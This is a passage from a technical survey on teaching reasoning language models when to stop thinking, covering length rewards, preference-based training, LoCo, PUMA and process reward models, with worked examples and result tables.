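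*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents JET, which also adds shortened traces to the training group. Reasoners rarely write short traces on their own, so an ordinary reward for brevity has few good examples to reinforce. JET cuts the reasoner's own traces at a series of points, has it answer from there, and gives shorter responses a higher reward only if they are correct. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 47.0% to 51.6% and responses became 46.3% shorter. Training without the cuts or the length reward gave 46.6% accuracy and made responses 24.2% shorter. With the 7-billion-parameter model, however, JET was less accurate than a competing method that only rewards responses for meeting a target length. JET averaged 75.2% over five mathematics sets, while the competing method averaged 76.9% with fewer tokens.

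Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, argue against rewarding the shortest correct trace because it teaches a model to commit to an answer too soon, which hurts on problems where it should try several approaches. A result from Dai and colleagues supports this concern for a plain length penalty, which lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 64.4% to 55.0%, while S-GRPO left it unchanged.

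Qu and colleagues propose an alternative, meta reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards progress. They divide a trace into episodes, such as separate attempts or checks, and force answers before and after each one to estimate the chance of a correct answer. Each episode gets a bonus equal to the change in that chance, on top of the usual reward for a correct final answer. In the ages example, the stretch from 384 to 512 tokens would get a large bonus, and the stretches after it almost none. The aim is to minimize *cumulative regret*, the gap between the reasoner's chance of success and that of the best possible reasoner, summed over all episodes. The method needed about two-thirds as many tokens as GRPO to reach the same accuracy.

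This bonus assigns credit more precisely than S-GRPO does because it rewards the specific episode that changed the outcome, although estimating the value of a single episode is a separate problem. The bonus still trains reasoning and stopping together, so if traces become shorter, the reasoner may be finding the answer sooner, checking it less, or both.

A developer can also train the stop model and the reasoner in stages. *SLPO* (2026), which deals with models that reason in hidden states instead of text, first trains a stop unit on whether the answer is correct at each possible length, and then trains the unit and the reasoner together on the final outcome. A developer can instead train the reasoner for brevity, freeze it and then add a stop model. Ehab and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write short traces. On MATH-500, OS-Pruner at λ =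 0.00005 reduced the model's reasoning from 1,096 tokens to 891, and accuracy rose from 85.6% to 86.7%. On AIME, the same setting saved 35.3% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 44.4% to 39.8%.

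## Learning from preferences between partial answers

Most of the training methods so far depend on software that can check an answer against either a key or the reasoner's final answer. Neither check works for writing a letter of complaint or summarizing a contract, because these tasks have no answer key and two drafts almost never match word for word. A person or another language model can still pick the better of two drafts, and a stop model could learn from these choices.

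### From a judge's choice to a stop decision

The developer records a trace, chooses a checkpoint and collects both the partial answer at that checkpoint and an answer the reasoner gives after more reasoning. A judge reads the question and both answers, without knowing which came first, and picks one or declares a tie. The result is recorded as μ, which is 1 if the judge prefers the later answer, 0 if it prefers the earlier one and 0.5 for a tie.

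The stop model sees only the question and the prefix. It outputs a score *d* for how strongly a judge would favor waiting, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns *d* into a probability:

P(judge prefers the later answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

This is the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for video clips, with *d* in place of the difference between two scores. Training minimizes the logistic loss, summed over all recorded choices:

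loss = −[μ × log P + (1 − μ) × log(1 − P)]

In the ages example, the partial answer is 119 at 384 tokens and 109 at 512. A judge who checks the arithmetic picks 109, so μ is 1. If the stop model gives this prefix a *d* of 0, the predicted chance of that choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if *d* is 2, where the predicted chance is 88%, and rises to 2.13 if *d* is −2. Training therefore raises *d* for this prefix and similar ones. After training, the reasoner continues while *d* is above a threshold.

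The developer also has to decide how much reasoning comes before the later answer. At 256 tokens, the partial answer is 112. The next one is 119, also wrong, so comparing those two gives a judge little reason to prefer waiting. The judge would have a reason if the later answer were the one at 512 tokens. The judge should compare the partial answer with the one that the stop model would eventually accept if it continued, which changes as the stop model learns.

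Training on expected outcomes uses a score for every possible stop and recalculates the value of continuing at each update, whereas a fixed set of preference pairs covers only the comparisons someone made. Comparing every pair takes 21 judgments for a trace with seven partial answers and 780 for one with 40. To reduce this number, judges can compare a sample of the pairs. A reward model fitted to their judgments can then score each answer separately, and those scores can replace correctness.

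In one version of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of as the agent's behavior changed. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. A stop model for a frozen reasoner should be less vulnerable to outdated comparisons, since its decisions don't change the text of the traces, only which of the recorded answers matter.

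### A preference doesn't measure the gain

Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 and that another stretch of reasoning costs 0.02. At a certain kind of prefix, waiting corrects a wrong answer one time in ten and otherwise changes nothing. A judge who takes the cost into account prefers stopping in 90% of the pairs, because waiting wastes 0.02. In the other 10%, waiting gains 0.98. The average gain from waiting is

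0.1 × 0.98 − 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.08

The stop model should therefore wait, but the judges favor stopping by nine to one. The logistic loss is lowest at *d* = log(0.1 / 0.9), or about −2.2, so a stop model with its threshold at zero stops. More data would only bring its estimate of *d* closer to −2.2.

A developer who knew that every correction was worth a full point could lower the threshold and continue whenever judges prefer waiting more than 2% of the time. This rule fails if corrections differ in value. Suppose that at another kind of prefix, one time in ten, waiting fixes a slip worth 0.05 points. The judge again prefers stopping in 90% of the pairs, but waiting now loses 0.015 points on average. The preference data are identical for the two kinds of prefix, although the right decision is to continue at the first and stop at the second.

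*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. In its example, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worthwhile only if the prize is more than 10. A judge who compares outcomes without mistakes prefers winning to the safe option, and the safe option to losing. These preferences are the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, so even an unlimited number of them can't show whether the agent should gamble.

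The Bradley–Terry model can recover the size of a gain only from how inconsistently judges choose. It assumes that people choose almost at random between nearly equal answers and more reliably between very different ones. If judges in the first example followed the formula exactly, they would prefer waiting in 49.5% of the pairs where it changes nothing and 72.7% of those where it corrects the answer, or 51.8% overall, which correctly favors waiting. If they were a hundred times more sensitive to the same differences, they would prefer waiting in only about 21% of pairs, so more reliable judges can lead the stop model to the wrong decision.

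Real judges also make some mistakes however large the difference is. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95% even when one option is far better than the other.

One remedy is to ask for *graded preferences*, in which the judge also says how much better the chosen answer is. The average grade can then reflect a rare but large gain. However, Christiano and colleagues found that people gave comparisons much more consistently than absolute scores, so grades may also be somewhat less consistent than plain comparisons. In their simulated robot tasks, training a reward model on comparisons also worked much better than training it on exact total rewards, probably because the rewards varied so much in scale. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

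A second remedy is to have the judge compare sets of outcomes. Knox and colleagues point out that preferences between lotteries (distributions over possible outcomes) contain the information that preferences between single outcomes lack. For stopping, a judge could see ten continuations of similar prefixes at once, with one corrected answer and a combined penalty of 0.20. Waiting is clearly better in that comparison, but the judge has ten times as much to read.

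The developer can also score each answer against a fixed rubric and average the scores. This gives the stop model a direct estimate of the gain, if the judge applies the rubric consistently.

Whichever of these a developer chooses, it helps to have judges compare only the answers and ignore how many tokens each one took. In the first example, judges would then call nine of the ten pairs a tie and prefer the later answer in the tenth, so no pair would favor the earlier answer. The developer can subtract a penalty for tokens afterward and change it without collecting new judgments.

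The way the developer penalizes longer reasoning matters because preference scores have no natural zero or unit. Adding the same constant to every answer's score changes nothing under a per-token penalty, since every stopping rule gains the same amount. Under the discount that Oh and Lee use for StreamStop, adding a positive constant favors stopping early, because the discount shrinks the constant less at early stops. Doubling every score makes no difference under a discount, but it halves the weight of a per-token penalty relative to the scores. Either way, the developer needs some judgment of absolute quality to set the trade-off between quality and length.

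A stop model can't learn how much to penalize each token from comparisons of equally long stretches of reasoning. Knox and colleagues show that a constant reward or penalty per step cancels out when a judge compares the total rewards of two stretches of the same length. In their example grid, an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. If each step earned a point instead, all those comparisons would come out the same, but the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever. Similarly, a stop model that learned to expect a reward for every token would never stop.

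In the simulated robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used, an episode normally ended when the robot fell over, and an agent could learn something about the task from that ending alone. They therefore replaced such endings with a penalty and let the episode continue. As a result, the experiments that established learning from human preferences in deep reinforcement learning did not include the decision about when to end.

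### Progress so far or expected result

Two pieces of unfinished reasoning are harder to compare than two finished answers, because a judge can favor either the one that has achieved more so far or the one that is likely to lead to a better result.

The formula for video clips assumes that people judge a clip by the total reward within it, ignoring what happens afterward. In practice, people looked ahead. In the driving game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress toward passing another car. A standard learning algorithm struggled with this game because it rarely passed a car by chance, and the agent trained on the raters' choices outperformed one trained on the game's own score. But raters needed enough context to look ahead. In another game, Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that the short clips were confusing.

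Knox and colleagues separate the two kinds of judgment with two definitions. The *partial return* of a stretch is the sum of the rewards within it. Its *regret* is how much worse it was than the best possible behavior. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

where V is the best total reward available from that point on.

In the ages example, the stretches from 256 to 512 tokens and from 512 to 768 have the same partial return but different regret. With a penalty of 1/5,000 per token, each has a partial return of −0.0512. At 256 tokens, the best plan is to continue to 512 and stop, which is worth 1 − 0.0512 = 0.9488. At 512, stopping immediately is worth 1, so the regret of the first stretch is 0.9488 − (−0.0512 + 1) = 0. Stopping immediately is also worth 1 at 768, so the regret of the second stretch is 1 − (−0.0512 + 1) = 0.0512.

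A judge who compares the two stretches by partial return has no preference, while one who compares them by regret prefers the first. Training a stop model requires the regret-based preference, because the regret of 0.0512 is what the reasoner loses by continuing after the correct answer has settled.

To find out which definition people follow, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge a delivery van's routes on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move lost one or two points, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The workers learned the rules, with points presented as amounts of money, and drove the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing workers who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from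 50 people.

The regret model predicted these preferences better. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice each person made, so the advantage was small and people's choices remained hard to predict.

Knox and colleagues also found that the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model when they learned reward functions from small subsets of about 18 to 90 preferences. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the partial-return model. Without that batch, the partial-return model's van drove worse than one that moved at random.

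The workers could see the whole map, including the destination, but someone reading half of a proof cannot see how far away the answer is. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognize good decisions, which is less realistic when they know less about the subject. A judge who can't look ahead in an unfinished derivation may judge it by visible progress, such as a tidy calculation, even if that progress doesn't help reach the answer.

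How people judge also affects how a developer can use the fitted scores. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people's choices reflect regret but a developer treats the scores as rewards for single steps. For a stop model, a score that reflects regret already includes the value of later reasoning, so adding the value of later checkpoints would count that value twice.

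The two definitions agree when both options start from the same point, have predictable results and run to the end. Comparing two finished answers from the same prefix nearly meets these conditions, which is a good reason to show judges answers rather than fragments of reasoning. The match isn't exact because the later answer is only one of many that the reasoner might have produced.

### LoCo: two endings for the same prefix

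The most direct way to use preferences at a fixed prefix is to train the reasoner itself on them. *Think Less, Locally* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called LoCo (local compression). It keeps the prefix fixed up to the point where the reasoner seems to start repeating itself, then trains the reasoner to prefer a shorter ending to the one it originally wrote.

Yuan and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as their reasoner. It wrote three solutions to each of 14,027 mathematics questions, and they kept the shortest correct one for each question. They split its reasoning at paragraph breaks and measured the reasoner's confidence in each paragraph as the average probability of the most likely next token. They flagged paragraphs whose confidence was in the lowest quarter and whose change in confidence from the previous paragraph was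 in the highest quarter.

Low and unstable confidence can also mean that the problem is hard. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, therefore used the problem, the reasoning so far and the next paragraph to classify that paragraph as redundant, necessary or part of the final answer. Only points followed by a redundant paragraph stayed in the data.

The reasoner then wrote eight new continuations from each frozen prefix. The shortest one that reached the correct answer became the preferred continuation, and the original became the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues kept a pair only if it saved at least 300 tokens, with at most three pairs per question.

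In one pair, the question states that July 3, 2030 is a Wednesday and asks for the weekday of July 14. After 28 paragraphs, the reasoner had worked out that it was a Sunday and confirmed this by listing the days and by dividing by seven. The preferred continuation takes 212 tokens to note that several methods agree, end the reasoning and write out a short solution. The original takes 986. It considers starting from a different date, drops the idea, repeats the division by seven and lists all the days again before giving the same answer.

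This example also shows that LoCo can cut a trace late. The frozen prefix already contains several unnecessary checks, and training on the pair does not discourage them. On average, LoCo's cuts came 57% of the way through a trace, and about half were in the last 40%.

LoCo trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO scores a continuation *y* by how much more likely it has become since training began:

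score(y) = β × log [P_trained(y | prefix) / P_original(y | prefix)]

The loss is the logistic loss for a judge who always picks the shorter continuation:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(score(original) − score(shorter)))]

At the start, both scores are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, as in LoCo, and training raises the log-probability of the shorter continuation by 5 and lowers that of the original by 5. The scores are then 0.5 and −0.5, the predicted probability that the shorter one is preferred is 73%, and the loss falls to 0.31. Both continuations follow the same prefix, so the loss compares only what comes after it.

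The trained reasoner's output was 41.7% to 45.4% shorter on five sets of mathematics problems. On MATH-500, accuracy hardly changed, at 91.8% compared with 91.9%. Training also shortened output on three sets of programming problems, which were absent from the training data, though by less (23.4% to 36.3%). Accuracy on these problems stayed level or improved.

Yuan and colleagues also varied how they made the pairs. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and tokens per response.

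| Source of the training pairs | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original reasoner) | 90.3%, 6,285 | 50.8%, 13,493 | 37.9%, 15,134 |
| Shortest and longest correct solutions | 90.9%, 5,957 | 54.2%, 12,002 | 40.4%, 12,740 |
| LoCo's cuts, shorter endings by GPT-5.4 | 90.6%, 4,083 | 52.9%, 9,204 | 39.6%, 9,690 |
| Random cuts | 88.4%, 3,679 | 48.3%, 7,880 | 38.8%, 9,151 |
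| Evenly spaced cuts | 89.4%, 3,573 | 48.8%, 7,895 | 36.7%, 8,627 |
| LoCo | 91.6%, 3,663 | 54.2%, 7,364 | 40.4%, 8,291 |

Training on pairs of whole solutions reduced token use by only 5% to 16%. Two whole solutions can take different approaches from the first line, so comparing them gives little information about where to stop. Training on pairs that share a prefix reduced token use far more, even when the cuts were placed at random. Most of the shortening therefore seems to come from the shared prefix, while choosing the cuts carefully mainly protects accuracy.

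The evidence that LoCo protects accuracy is weaker. The AIME sets have 30 problems each, and the reported spread in accuracy is about four to seven points. The random and evenly spaced cuts also came earlier on average than LoCo's, at 47% and 50% of the trace, so cutting later, rather than finding redundant paragraphs, may partly explain why LoCo kept its accuracy. Comparing LoCo with random cuts made equally late would help settle this.

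LoCo's shorter endings can also be correct by luck. Suppose that finishing quickly from a certain prefix gives the correct answer only a quarter of the time. At least one of eight quick attempts will still be correct in 90% of cases, and LoCo can then use that attempt as the preferred ending. The check for redundancy should exclude many such prefixes, but the preference pair doesn't record how many of the other attempts failed, so it contains no information about the risk of finishing quickly.

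An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely*, guarded against luck more directly. They split each trace into segments, had the reasoner answer ten times after each segment, and cut the trace at the first point where all ten answers were correct. A point with a 90% success rate would still pass this test about a third of the time. They then sampled four endings, kept the shortest correct one and removed segments that another language model judged unhelpful.

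When traces in which a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner had reached a wrong answer were edited this way, 15.6% of the edited versions ended correctly. Training the reasoner to prefer edited traces to long unedited ones raised accuracy by up to 12% and, in the best case, cut responses from about 5,000 tokens to 3,000.

Both methods need an answer key to build their pairs. In LoCo, the original and the shorter continuation are both correct, so the preference rewards only brevity. No pair shows the reasoner a case where longer reasoning corrected a mistake.

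### The same exit points with three training methods

*Stop When Reasoning Converges*, which introduced the stopping method PUMA, also used PUMA's stopping points to train a reasoner in three ways. The reasoner was the same 7-billion-parameter model as in LoCo and was trained on 12,000 mathematics problems.

For imitation, the reasoner learned to reproduce about 6,500 traces that PUMA had shortened. For DPO, it learned to prefer the shortened trace to the full one in about 5,800 pairs, again only when both led to a correct answer. For reinforcement learning with GRPO, it answered from prefixes that PUMA's redundancy detector had flagged, and received a higher reward for short correct answers. None of the trained versions uses PUMA when answering questions. The table gives accuracy and the share of tokens saved.

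| Test set | Original reasoner | PUMA, reasoner unchanged | Imitation | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.0%, 0% | 89.6%, 38.6% | 91.4%, 21.9% | 90.6%, 39.3% | 90.2%, 42.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0%, 0% | 60.0%, 30.3% | 53.3%, 32.7% | 56.7%, 59.4% | 56.7%, 35.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0%, 0% | 49.0%, 4.0% | 56.1%, 3.3% | 45.0%, 47.7% | 54.0%, 26.6% |
| Average | 63.0%, 0% | 66.2%, 24.3% | 66.9%, 19.3% | 64.1%, 48.8% | 67.0%, 34.9% |

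Of the three trained versions, DPO saved the most tokens but had the lowest average accuracy. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, PUMA itself stopped late and saved only 4% of the tokens. The reasoner trained with DPO saved 47.7%, and its accuracy fell by four points, or about eight questions. It had learned to write less even on questions where PUMA rarely found a good place to stop, rather than to stop where PUMA would.

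The training pairs can explain this. A shortened trace is the opening part of the full one, so the tokens they share cancel out in the DPO loss, leaving only a choice at one prefix between ending the reasoning and continuing it. Every pair prefers ending, because the data include only cases where stopping was safe. Adding pairs that prefer continuing, taken from prefixes where stopping would have led to a wrong answer, might have taught the reasoner to continue in such cases.

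The comparison with GRPO is less clear than it looks in the table. In the GRPO version, the software closed the reasoning before the reasoner wrote the tokens that earned the reward, so training never directly changed the probability of stopping. A control with GRPO and regularly spaced exit points saved slightly more tokens (37.4%), but its average accuracy was only 63.2%. The choice of exit points appears to affect accuracy more than length. DPO had no such control, so it is unclear how much of its saving depends on PUMA's choice of exit points.

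### Preferences learned from the first half of a response

A stop model trained on preferences would have to predict from unfinished text which finished answer a judge will prefer. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the beginnings of two responses are often enough to predict which one is preferred.

They took pairs of responses in which one was already labeled "better", cut both responses to the same fraction of their length and trained reward models on the shortened pairs. They then tested the models on RewardBench, a standard set of preference judgments. The first three rows of the table show total accuracy on RewardBench, and the last row shows average accuracy over four qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, in UltraFeedback's own test data.

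| Training data | Full response | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| SHP, written and judged by people | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 67.1% |
| UltraFeedback, four qualities | 88.0% | 88.3% | 87.0% | not tested |

For the four qualities, accuracy was still 79.5% with the first fifth of each response and 70.5% with the first tenth. A Llama model trained with DPO on the first half of each Skywork response did about as well against a standard opponent as one trained on complete responses. A model trained on only the first quarter did no better than it had before training.

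Results varied widely between kinds of task, which the totals don't show. When the Skywork responses were cut to their first 40%, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.0% on reasoning questions but fell from 80.7% to 70.4% on ordinary chat. The gain on reasoning questions suggests that the full responses contained misleading cues, perhaps related to length, and is poor evidence that the later reasoning was unimportant.

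These results support using reward models on unfinished text, but they don't directly help with deciding when to stop. The two responses in a preference pair usually differ from the start, so their openings can reveal which is better, whereas the options in a stop decision share the same opening. A reward model may correctly predict from that opening that the answer will be good, yet fail to predict whether more reasoning would improve it. Qi and colleagues also warn that training on openings can improve test scores while moving a model further from what people value.

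### The missing test of a separate stop model

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a separate stop model on human or model preferences. The closest existing stop models are OS-Pruner, which Ehab and colleagues trained on correct answers, and StreamStop, which Oh and Lee trained on agreement with the action taken after full reasoning. LoCo, PUMA's DPO experiment and the work of An and colleagues use preferences, but they train the reasoner and derive the preferences from answer keys. They support the claim that comparing two endings of one prefix can teach a model to finish sooner, but provide no evidence on whether a judge's opinions could replace the answer key.

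On questions with checkable answers, a judge would add little to labels based on agreement. When a trace has settled on a wrong answer, as in the cases Brown and colleagues counted, a judge would see the same wrong answer twice and could only call a tie. A judge could help when a trace replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, because agreement labels favor continuing until the wrong answer appears. But Mo and colleagues found few such cases.

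Checkable questions would still be best for a first test. An experimenter could have a judge compare partial answers without seeing the answer key, then train one stop model on the judge's choices and an identical one on the key. The difference in accuracy between the two models at the same token count would show how much the judge's errors lower it. The test would also show whether the judge favors longer or more persuasive answers, which would be much harder to detect on open-ended tasks.

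## Judging unfinished reasoning

A judge who compares two answers at least has two finished pieces of text to read. A stop model has only a prefix. Researchers have trained models to judge prefixes in three different senses, and papers often use the word "correct" for all of them:

- *Validity*: the latest step follows from what came before it.
- *Prospects*: the reasoner is likely to reach the correct answer if it continues from here.
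- *Readiness*: the reasoner will give the correct answer if its reasoning ends here.

### Three verdicts on one prefix

The three can differ even on an easy problem like the ages example, where Allen is 99 now and the answer is 109. The verdicts below are on four made-up prefixes and assume a reasoner that usually solves such problems and checks its work.

| The prefix ends with | Valid step? | Good prospects? | Ready? |
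|---|---|---|---|
| "There are 18 parts, so each part is 9 years." | yes | yes | no |
| "Each part is 9 years, so Allen is 11 × 9 = 89." | no | yes, if the reasoner checks the total | no |
| "Allen is 99, so in ten years he will be 109." | yes | yes | yes |
| "He will be 109. To check, Darrell is 7 × 9 = 56." | no | yes | yes |

On a problem beyond the reasoner's ability, a prefix can also consist entirely of valid steps and still have poor prospects.

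A stop model has to predict readiness. Stopping at a valid step would end the reasoning in the first row before Allen's age appears, while requiring valid steps would prolong the reasoning in the last row because of a slip that doesn't affect the answer. Prospects alone can't determine when to stop either, since they are good in all four rows.

Prospects are useful when compared with readiness, because the gap between the two largely determines the value of waiting. That value is high in the first row and negative in the third. If the chance of success is low both now and later, the reasoner is stuck and may as well stop. Ni and colleagues' BELT method estimates both chances, but most research on judging unfinished reasoning has dealt with validity or with prospects alone.

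### Judging whether a step is valid

Besides the halter, Creswell and Shanahan trained a *value function*, a language model that labels the latest step of a partial proof "correct" or "incorrect". Their positive examples were the opening steps of worked proofs. To make a negative example, they replaced one of the statements behind a step with a random one from the list and had the inference model draw a conclusion from the altered set. To answer a question, the system proposes several candidate steps at a time and keeps the ones with the highest probability of "correct" under the value function. With this search, the complete system answered 78.1% of the EntailmentBank questions and 88.1% of the ProofWriter questions correctly.

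A conclusion can be valid even when a premise has been swapped. In the airport example, suppose we replace the statement about congestion with the statement that airports have runways. The model might then conclude that airports have pathways for airplanes, which is true but doesn't help answer the question. Creswell and Shanahan count a step as correct only if it is valid and on the shortest proof. By that definition, a sound but unnecessary check is "incorrect", which is appropriate for a system that is supposed to finish.

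Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected human judgments on a much larger scale. Their labelers marked each step of a mathematics solution as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for steps that were subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on it to produce a *process reward model*, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution.

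Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. They generated up to 1,860 solutions per problem and picked the one with the highest score, which was correct for 78.2% of the problems in a 500-problem subset of the MATH test set. On 234 questions from newer exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. These figures measure how well a model chooses among finished solutions, which is easier than judging an unfinished one.

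The scoring method also works poorly for long reasoning. If a model gives every step a 98% chance of being correct, the product of those probabilities is 82% after 10 steps but only 5% after 150. A stop model that used this product would become less likely to stop as the trace got longer, even if nothing had gone wrong.

Lightman and colleagues had people label each solution only up to its first mistake, partly to reduce the cost of labeling. A model trained on these labels is trained on no steps that follow an error, including those where a reasoner notices the mistake and corrects it.

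### Step judgments on long traces

Reasoning models often make mistakes and later repair them, and process reward models handle this inconsistently. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) measured how often three process reward models recognized such solutions as correct, compared with solutions that contained no mistakes. All the solutions ended with the correct answer.

| Process reward model | No mistakes | Repaired mistakes |
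|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

To train a better one, they had a reasoning model label steps by two rules. A step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong, and a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is right. On their own test of single steps, the resulting model had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best of the others. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are truly in the class with the share of the class that a model finds.)

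Finding the mistakes in a long trace is harder still. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a benchmark built from 1,236 traces by early reasoning models. The traces average about 4,400 tokens, and annotators with graduate degrees marked the sections that contained errors. The best process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had an F1 score of 29 out of 100, and a version with ten times as many parameters scored 26. The section that the smaller model scored lowest contained an error in about half of the traces.

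Ordinary language models prompted to find the errors did somewhat better, with GPT-4 Turbo reaching 41. Their scores fell as the traces got longer, while the scores of the process reward models, which go through a trace section by section, stayed about the same. DeepSeek-R1 was 36% worse at criticizing its own traces than those of other models, which is a modest reason to use a separate model as the judge. All the models in this test are from early 2025 or before, so today's best models would probably find more errors.

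The same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model looks much stronger on shorter solutions. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the Qwen model's average ProcessBench score as 73.5, compared with 31.5 for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B. The two benchmarks are scored differently, but the gap between 73.5 and 29 is too wide for that alone to explain.

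Process reward models also tend to accept wrong steps more often than they reject correct ones. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model accepted 95.4% of correct steps on another benchmark, PRMBench, but rejected only 30.7% of wrong ones. They trace this partly to the training data, PRM800K, in which 73.1% of the steps are correct although only 14.2% of the solutions are. A model can therefore do well in training by approving nearly every step.

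Letting a step judge with these error rates veto a stop would be a mistake. Suppose a prefix has 20 steps, the judge's errors are independent, and the software refuses to stop if the judge rejects any step. The veto would block 61% of stops at prefixes without mistakes and still allow 28% of stops at prefixes with one wrong step.

Progress since then has depended heavily on the source of the labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained with a new method beat a conventionally supervised one on ProcessBench, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on many more step labels, still had the best overall result. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier for proofs in ordinary language, using labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, instead of human judgments. Far fewer models are available outside mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark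 of logical and scientific reasoning, counts only two open process reward models trained exclusively on other subjects.

### Estimating prospects from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, so most developers now let the reasoner produce the labels. They take a prefix, sample several completions of it, called *rollouts*, and count how many end with the correct answer. Peiyi Wang and colleagues popularized this approach in 2023 with Math-Shepherd. Given *n* rollouts, there are two common ways to label the prefix:

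soft label = number of correct rollouts / n

hard label = 1 if at least one rollout is correct, otherwise 0

The soft label estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct, given the question and the steps so far. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the prefix success probability in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*. Many papers nevertheless use the soft label to indicate whether the last step was valid, which is a different property.

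With few rollouts the estimate is rough. If the true success rate is *p*, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With eight rollouts and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 0.18, so estimates from 32% to 68% are common. To judge a single step, a developer compares the estimates for the prefixes before and after it, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.18² + 0.18²), or about 0.25. A step that raises the true success rate from 50% to 60% will therefore seem to lower it about a quarter of the time. Detecting a change of five percentage points at two standard errors takes about 800 rollouts for each prefix.

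Hard labels have a different weakness, which is that they are often positive even when the reasoner is unlikely to succeed. With eight rollouts, a prefix from which the reasoner succeeds only 10% of the time gets a positive label in 57% of cases, and guessing on a question with four options gets one in 90% of cases.

Li and colleagues accept the noise and train a model to report it. Their process reward model, BetaPRM, predicts a mean success rate μ for each prefix and a concentration κ, which expresses how sure the model is of that mean. Training maximizes the probability of the observed count, such as 11 correct rollouts out of 16, instead of treating 11/16 as the truth. The uncertainty is then

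σ = √(μ × (1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

At a mean of 50%, a κ of 15 gives a σ of 0.125, the same as the standard error of 16 rollouts. In tests on mathematics questions with images, BetaPRM was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more accurate than a standard process reward model at choosing among 16 solutions. Li and colleagues also used σ to stop sampling new solutions once the best one was reliably ahead, which reduced token use by up to 33.6%. Their method limits the number of solutions rather than the length of each trace, but a stop model could use σ similarly, letting the trace continue when its estimate is unreliable.

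### StepWiser

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built the most complete system of this kind in *STEPWISER*. They first had to define a step before labeling any, because splitting at blank lines often separates an equation from the sentence that introduces it. They had a large Llama model divide correct solutions into chunks that each serve one purpose, such as setting up an equation or checking an answer. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, to mark the chunks as they write. After fine-tuning, the larger model's solutions averaged 6.8 steps, down from 9.9, and its accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at 73.3%.

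Next they sampled 16 rollouts after every chunk, for solutions to 40,000 problems. With the larger model this took about 14 days on eight GPUs. They turned the success rates into positive and negative labels in three ways:

- *Any success*: positive if at least one rollout is correct. This is the hard label from Math-Shepherd.
- *Ratio*: positive if the success rate after the chunk, divided by the rate before it, exceeds a threshold (0.7 for the larger model).
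- *Success plus progress*: positive if the success rate, plus a weighted change in the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, is above zero.

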